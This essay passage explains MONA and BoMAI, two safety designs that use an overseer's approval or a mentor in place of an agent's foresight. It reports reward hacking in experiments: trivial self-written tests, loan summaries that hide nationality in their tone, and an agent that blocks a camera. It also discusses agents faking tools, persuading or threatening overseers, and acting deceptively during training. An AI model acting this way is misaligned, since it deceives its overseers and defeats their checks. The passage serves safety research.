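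Short-sighted agents can also explore without payment if their tastes differ. *Incentivizing Exploration by Heterogeneous Users* (Chen, Frazier and Kempe, 2018) studies myopic users with private preferences. Shi and colleagues note that such users together try every arm because each arm suits someone. *Incentivising Exploration and Recommendations for Contextual Bandits with Payments* (2020) reports that greedy choice without payments worked well on real data but did consistently worse than the paper's payment scheme on some artificial data.

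### Trained AI systems as the agents

Some of these assumptions fit AI systems better than people. A designer sets the agent's reward, so a bonus is in the same units as the reward for the task. The designer can also usually see which action the agent took. A bonus costs the designer no money, so the budget in Frazier and colleagues' formula has no direct counterpart. The designer still loses reward during the trials and risks training the agent to prefer whatever earns the bonus.

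Biased feedback is also easier to avoid. A shop can't separate a customer's gratitude for a discount from their opinion of the camera, but an agent's designer can record the bonus and the task reward separately. The feedback is still biased if the agent learns from their sum.

The assumption that agents understand an offer before they act is often false. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent responds to rewards it has already received, so a bonus for an action it never takes has no effect. The designer has to get the agent to try the action some other way, for example by making some of its actions random. In a new environment, the designer also may not know the odds or how many choices are left, both of which are needed to work out the right payment.

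Recommendation schemes are harder to transfer, because they depend on agents that reason correctly from their beliefs and lack the principal's information. Copies of a language model that read a shared log of results already have that information. A designer who controls the agents also seldom needs to persuade them, and can make them try every arm, as in the experiments with Gemma 2.

Persuasion and payment are more relevant when AI agents work for different owners. Simchowitz and Slivkins give the example of programs that bid in advertising auctions or trade on a stock exchange. Many of these programs take part only occasionally, so they have little reason to explore to benefit the whole market. The market's operator can't reprogram them, but it can offer payments or control what information they receive.

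## An overseer's judgment in place of the agent's foresight

A principal who pays short-sighted agents to explore has to know in advance what a trial is worth. In MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), an overseer makes this judgment by forecasting how useful each action will be later. The agent receives the forecast as an immediate reward, so it can make a long-term investment while looking only one step ahead.

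### A reward now for usefulness later

In a situation s, a MONA agent picks the action a with the highest value of

r(s, a) + A(s, a).

Here r is the immediate reward and A is the *non-myopic approval*, the overseer's forecast of how much the action will improve later prospects. The agent ignores all later rewards, as at γ = 0. For example, suppose writing a tool gives an immediate reward of −6 and each later use adds 2. If the overseer expects ten uses, its approval of 20 brings the total to 14, and the agent writes the tool. If the overseer expects only two uses, its approval of 4 brings the total to −2, and the agent doesn't write it.

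The approval can come from a person's ratings, a hand-written rule or another AI system, but Farquhar and colleagues rule out forecasts that draw on what happened after the action, because these could let the agent again learn to cheat over several steps. The table lists ways of forming the approval from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer forms the approval | Main limit or risk |
|---|---|
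| Imagines finishing the task without the agent | Rewards only steps that the overseer could make use of |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | Rewards only steps whose use the overseer can see |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may count an unnoticed trick as a success |
| Finishes the task, for real or in a simulation | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a trick |
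| Has the agent finish the task in a simulation | Rewards any trick that works in the simulation |
| Has the agent finish the task for real | Same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

Farquhar and colleagues used the second method in their main experiments and expect it to be the right choice in many cases.

They also prove two results for ideal conditions. If A equals the reward that the best possible policy would go on to collect, the MONA agent behaves optimally. This choice of A amounts to shaping with true long-run values. If A equals the reward that an expert would go on to collect, the agent does at least as well as the expert in every situation.

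The agent can do much better than the expert and still miss investments. Suppose an expert visits three offices and queues for 10 minutes at each, although each has a side door that takes 4. The agent finds the side doors because they improve its immediate reward, so it finishes in 12 minutes instead of 30. It could finish in 8 by first spending 5 minutes fetching a pass that cuts each visit to 1 minute. But the expert would never use the pass, so having it doesn't raise the forecast of the expert's later reward, and the agent doesn't fetch it. An overseer who predicts what the agent could do with the pass can approve of fetching it, but only if the overseer recognizes what the pass is for.

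### Three test environments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In each, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards could reinforce earlier actions.

In the programming setting, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the program was mainly the share of those tests it passed. After about 500 training steps, ordinary reinforcement learning led the model to write the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on tests it hadn't written.

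The second setting used invented loan applications. The applicant's nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while their finances predicted it 70 percent of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model first summarized the application, with a penalty for mentioning nationality, and then decided from the summary alone. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it scored above 0.4 with almost no penalties, because it wrote more negative summaries for English applicants than for Welsh ones. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the stated nationality didn't affect its decisions.

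These two experiments are better evidence about removing bad incentives than about replacing foresight. Each used approval for only one narrow criterion, and neither task had a step that the model would have skipped without approval. In one loan experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. Ordinary reinforcement learning still produced summaries that hid nationality, so this part of the reward had little influence.

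The third setting, Camera Dropbox, depends much more on the approval. An agent on a four-by-four grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. The approval came from the calculated value of a policy that pushes in one box, as intended. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from the original researchers' released data. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes in 91.5 percent of cases, and behaved as intended in 7.7 percent. The MONA agent behaved as intended in 99.9 percent and never blocked the camera to push in both boxes.

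Without approval, agents in this setting needed a longer horizon to learn the task. A perfect forecast can therefore replace the agent's foresight in a small task, but the researchers had to solve the task themselves to produce that forecast.

MONA also worked on an agent that already cheated. Farquhar and colleagues started training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA replaced it with the intended behavior in about as many steps as it took to learn that behavior from scratch. This supports their explanation that MONA changes which behavior earns the most reward, since only keeping the agent from discovering the trick would not have changed a policy that already used it.

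### Noisy forecasts and forecasts based on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues then added random errors to the forecasts in Camera Dropbox. As the errors grew, the one-step agent did the task less reliably, and agents needed a longer horizon to do it well. Even with large errors, agents with some intermediate horizon performed well without cheating.

One-step agents are so sensitive to forecast errors partly because the differences between their options are small. Moving toward the goal instead of away from it often saves just two steps, which are worth 0.02. If each forecast has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the better move gets the lower score 44 percent of the time. At a standard deviation of 0.9, which the researchers tested, this rises to 49 percent. An agent with a longer horizon can also count the reward of 1 for the box itself, which errors are less likely to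 obscure.

Basing approval on outcomes brought the cheating back. In the loan setting, the researchers gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model and used the reward from the copy's decision as the approval. The agent again learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, because this led the copy to decisions that earned more reward. A short horizon had removed the agent's incentive to influence its own later decision, but this form of approval gave it the same incentive to influence the copy's decision.

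A practical overseer would be neither perfect nor randomly wrong, so Heath replaced the calculated forecasts in Camera Dropbox with learned ones. Two simple classifiers predicted how likely an action was to lead to the intended behavior and how likely it was to lead to cheating, and approval was the difference between the two. In the best of these runs, the agent never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time.

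This result is hard to interpret because that run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath points out that an agent which seldom gets a box into the hole has little chance to do it twice. Most of the configurations were also run only once. Longer training might produce competence, cheating or neither. The experiment does show how much of MONA's success in this setting depended on a forecast that no real overseer would have.

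### An agent that leaves exploration to a mentor

In MONA, the overseer evaluates the agent's actions. BoMAI, the theoretical agent in a sealed room, instead leaves exploration to a human mentor. Cohen and colleagues set all remaining rewards in an episode to zero if the operator opens the door early.

The mentor takes over for whole episodes, and does so more often when the agent expects to learn more about the world and about how the mentor behaves. In the other episodes, the agent maximizes reward according to the single world model it considers most probable.

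Cohen and colleagues prove that reliance on the mentor fades. If p is the probability that the mentor acts and the expected information gain is I, the agent expects to gain at least pI from the episode. Since p is at most ηI, where η is a constant, this is at least p²/η. The agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, H, so it can gain only a finite amount of information, and the sum of p² over all episodes must be finite too. In the real world, the expected sum is at most

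ηH / (w₁w₂),

where w₁ and w₂ are the probabilities the agent initially gave to the true model of the world and to the mentor's true way of acting.

For example, p could fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The mentor would then act in about ten of the first 10,000 episodes. But the proof doesn't establish how soon the decline begins. If η is 1, H is 10 and the agent gave each truth a probability of one in a thousand, the limit is 10 million, which would allow the mentor to act in each of the first 10 million episodes.

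The agent provably matches the mentor eventually, to within an arbitrarily small amount of expected reward per episode, if the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the possibilities it considers. To guarantee this, the agent has to consider so many possible worlds that nobody could run it.

The safety theorem needs a further assumption. The agent might come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, and so try to trick the operator into having someone alter that number later. Cohen and colleagues penalize models of the world according to how much memory they need during an episode. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model needs more memory than the true one if it lets the agent's influence on the outside world affect its current reward. As the penalty becomes more severe, the probability that the agent eventually settles on harmless models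 approaches 1. Their evidence is that, in a sample of ten simulated environments, programs for larger environments tended to use larger neural networks. They call this evidence preliminary, and they offer only informal arguments about the period before the agent settles.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee any exploration beyond the mentor's. In the earlier bandit example, if the mentor always plays the safe arm, the agent soon has nothing left to learn by watching. Its most probable model implies that the unknown arm pays 0, so it plays the safe arm forever and earns exactly as much as the mentor, as the theorem guarantees. If the mentor tries the unknown arm once in an early episode, the agent learns the result and averages 0.65 from then on. The mentor has to recognize that the trial is worth making, but doesn't have to quantify its value.

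### Can approval replace foresight?

A one-step agent makes an investment that costs c if its approval exceeds the approval for doing nothing by more than c. If the overseer's forecasts are right, it therefore invests exactly when a farsighted agent would. The argument that approval can replace foresight has four premises:

1. The overseer can recognize a good investment before it pays off.
2. The overseer can put a price on it.
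3. The agent can't win the approval without making the investment.
4. Rewarding the investment doesn't restore the motives that myopia removed.

### Recognizing an investment before it pays

Evaluating a plan is usually easier than inventing one, so an overseer can approve of good steps that they wouldn't have thought of. An overseer who knows the odds and rewards of the unknown arm can also see that it is worth trying when a hundred choices remain, without knowing how the trial will turn out. Many of the investments that short-sighted agents neglect are routine, such as asking what a user meant or saving a function for logging in, and an experienced overseer knows that they tend to be worthwhile.

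Overseers may judge badly even in routine cases. Zhang, Knox and Choi suspected this of annotators who rate clarifying questions. Simulating the next few turns, as CollabLLM does, would help the annotators, but in MONA's terms this means having the agent finish the task in a simulation. Farquhar and colleagues warn that doing so gives up most of MONA's safety benefits. Training annotators to think about later turns is safer, although their forecasts would be less accurate than simulation.

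Experiments whose use nobody foresees are harder for an overseer to judge. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 unusual experiments at a cost of 1 each, and one of them will lead to a discovery worth 1,000, but nobody can predict which one or what the discovery will be. An overseer who approves only experiments with a stated use will reject them all. But an overseer who knows from past research that about one in a hundred such experiments leads to a discovery this valuable can value each at 10 and approve them all. The historical record doesn't depend on the agent's actions, so using it doesn't break MONA's rule. An overseer can therefore approve some research without a foreseeable use, provided it belongs to a category with a known record.

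The overseer's judgment doesn't help when the agent knows something the overseer doesn't. Suppose the agent has information showing which of the 100 experiments will succeed, but can't explain it in terms the overseer understands. The overseer gives all the experiments the same approval, so the agent has no reason to choose the right one. If it can run only ten and picks them at random, it makes the discovery 10 percent of the time, whereas a farsighted agent would run the right experiment first.

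Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss to keep the agent from learning harmful strategies that the overseer can't understand. They doubt that MONA could have found AlphaGo's Move 37, because a MONA agent doesn't learn excellent strategies that the overseer can't understand either. In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so a strange move that wins is a good move. When the reward is an imperfect measure of what people want, a strange plan that scores well may be a breakthrough, or it may just exploit flaws in the reward.

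The mistake can also be permanent. An overseer who underrates a type of experiment will reject it and see no results from it, just as the customers in the review model never learn that an unpopular product is good. People can break this pattern by deliberately running some of the rejected experiments themselves.

*Open Problems with Myopia* describes an even narrower outcome. If a supervisor disapproves of anything they can't evaluate, the agent is limited to actions whose benefits are immediate and easy to explain. It would neglect many of the same investments as a myopic agent without an overseer.

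### Help from AI assistants

AI systems could help the overseer recognize more good investments. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) suggests using the boxed agent to criticize its own proposals. After finding that an earlier proposal was faulty, the operators start a new episode and ask the agent for the best argument that the next proposal will fail. A good criticism makes them better judges of later proposals. Myopia helps because an agent that cares only about the current episode has no reason to defend what it proposed in the last one.

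But the agent is rewarded for being convincing, whether or not it is right, so it might persuade the operators to reject an experiment that would have succeeded. Criticism is most useful when people can check it more easily than they could have discovered it, as when a critic points out that a trial has no control group. An unusual experiment may have no short, checkable argument in its favor.

The overseer could instead trust a stronger predictor without checking the reasons for its predictions. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the predictor may then be the weak point. In the loan setting, traders in a prediction market might notice that a summary reveals the applicant's nationality, correctly predict a high reward and never mention the trick. The overseer would approve the summary without knowing why it was likely to succeed.

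The assistant also has to learn its foresight somehow. An overseer could have used a program like AlphaGo to recognize that Move 37 was strong, but AlphaGo learned to evaluate positions from the results of complete games. If developers train an assistant on long-term results in a setting with an imperfect reward, it can learn the same tricks MONA is meant to prevent. Assistants are rapidly getting better at choosing experiments, according to *TasteVal*, so they may soon recognize many investments that people miss. The overseer would still have to decide which of their unexplained recommendations to trust.

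### Putting a price on it

An overseer who recognizes a good investment still has to approve of it strongly enough to outweigh the short-term loss. Setting the level of approval takes the same information as deciding how much to reward a short-sighted agent for a trial, and the agent again provides no check on an error in the amount.

The overseer's forecasts often don't have to be accurate. The agent compares only the actions available at the current step, so its choice stays the same if the overseer overstates all their benefits by the same amount. The can-collecting robot also still recharges if the forecasts understate the advantage of a full battery by half.

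In the noise experiments, random errors do little damage when one action is far better than the others, but a lot when progress depends on a series of small improvements. Many investments in knowledge depend on such a series, because a single observation often changes little until it is combined with others. An overseer can reduce the problem by judging larger steps, such as a complete experiment instead of each measurement, but this also gives the agent more room to cheat within a step.

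### Winning approval without the investment

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA gives the agent a direct incentive to influence the current approval. The agent can earn approval by writing a useful tool or one that merely looks useful. The boxed agent has the same incentive to convince its operator. Cohen and colleagues consider whether it might threaten to cause damage outside the room unless it gets a high reward. They think it would be difficult for the agent to make a credible threat, because it can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could choose to do nothing after leaving.

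Suppose making a real tool lowers the agent's reward by 6, making a fake lowers it by 1, and the overseer's approval adds 8 for anything that looks useful. The agent nets 2 from a real tool. If a fake passes inspection with probability q, the agent nets 8q − 1 from it on average, which is more than 2 when q is above 0.375. The overseer therefore has to catch at least five fakes in eight to keep faking from being more rewarding. If the overseer also deducts 8 for each fake it catches, catching five in sixteen is enough.

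Farquhar and colleagues reply that cheating within one step is usually easier to detect than cheating spread over several, and that developers should make steps small enough to evaluate. For instance, a programming model might write code that returns the expected answer to each test, but a reviewer can see this by reading the code. The overseer can also run a new tool at once, since MONA allows immediate rewards. This shows whether the tool works, but not whether it will ever be needed.

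More information doesn't always help the overseer. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the example of an agent that writes a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. The overseer can't predict the novel's effects without reading it, but may be persuaded by it and approve. If the agent explains its plans, the explanation can also mislead the overseer.

The most reliable check would be to wait and see whether anyone uses the tool. SAGE's reward for skill reuse works this way, because the agent earns it only when a function from one task contributes to success in the next. MONA rules out this check because it depends on outcomes, so removing the incentive for long-term tricks also removes the best protection against fake investments.

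### Motives that approval can bring back

A reward for keeping options open gives even a one-step agent a reason to seek power. Approval is more selective because the agent is rewarded only for steps the overseer endorses. If the overseer approves a request for extra computing power to finish an analysis, the agent has no reason to seek more in secret. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in their causal model, a MONA agent has no incentive to control any later situation or reward, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them.

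The proof concerns the training objective, and the finished system may reason differently. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent 1 now but takes 10 from every agent that acts after step 1,000. An agent that knows it is at an early step should press it. An agent unsure of its step might be one of those that lose 10, so it refrains if it thinks the chance of that is above 10 percent. Although it cares only about its own step, it acts as if it cared about later ones. The essay suggests that a system unsure whether it is in training or already in use might behave deceptively for a similar reason.

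A model that repeatedly earns approval for saving credentials, gathering data and requesting computing power may also form a habit of doing these things, and continue in situations that no overseer has considered. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model might cheat over several steps because of a "character" it acquired elsewhere in training, and that MONA does nothing to prevent this. Their experiments don't test whether approved investments lead to unapproved ones.

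The boxed agent avoids part of this problem, since it gets no reward for exploring. But it also has no reason to build anything for later episodes. The design therefore replaces the agent's foresight about exploration but not about tools and skills.

Developers might try to improve approval by comparing overseers' forecasts with later results and keeping the overseers who predict best. The agent would still receive no reward for those results. But if the results are measured by the same imperfect reward, the best predictors will be those who correctly expect tricks to succeed, and their approval will teach the agent to use those tricks. To avoid this, the developers would have to judge the results by what people actually wanted, which MONA assumes they can't always do.
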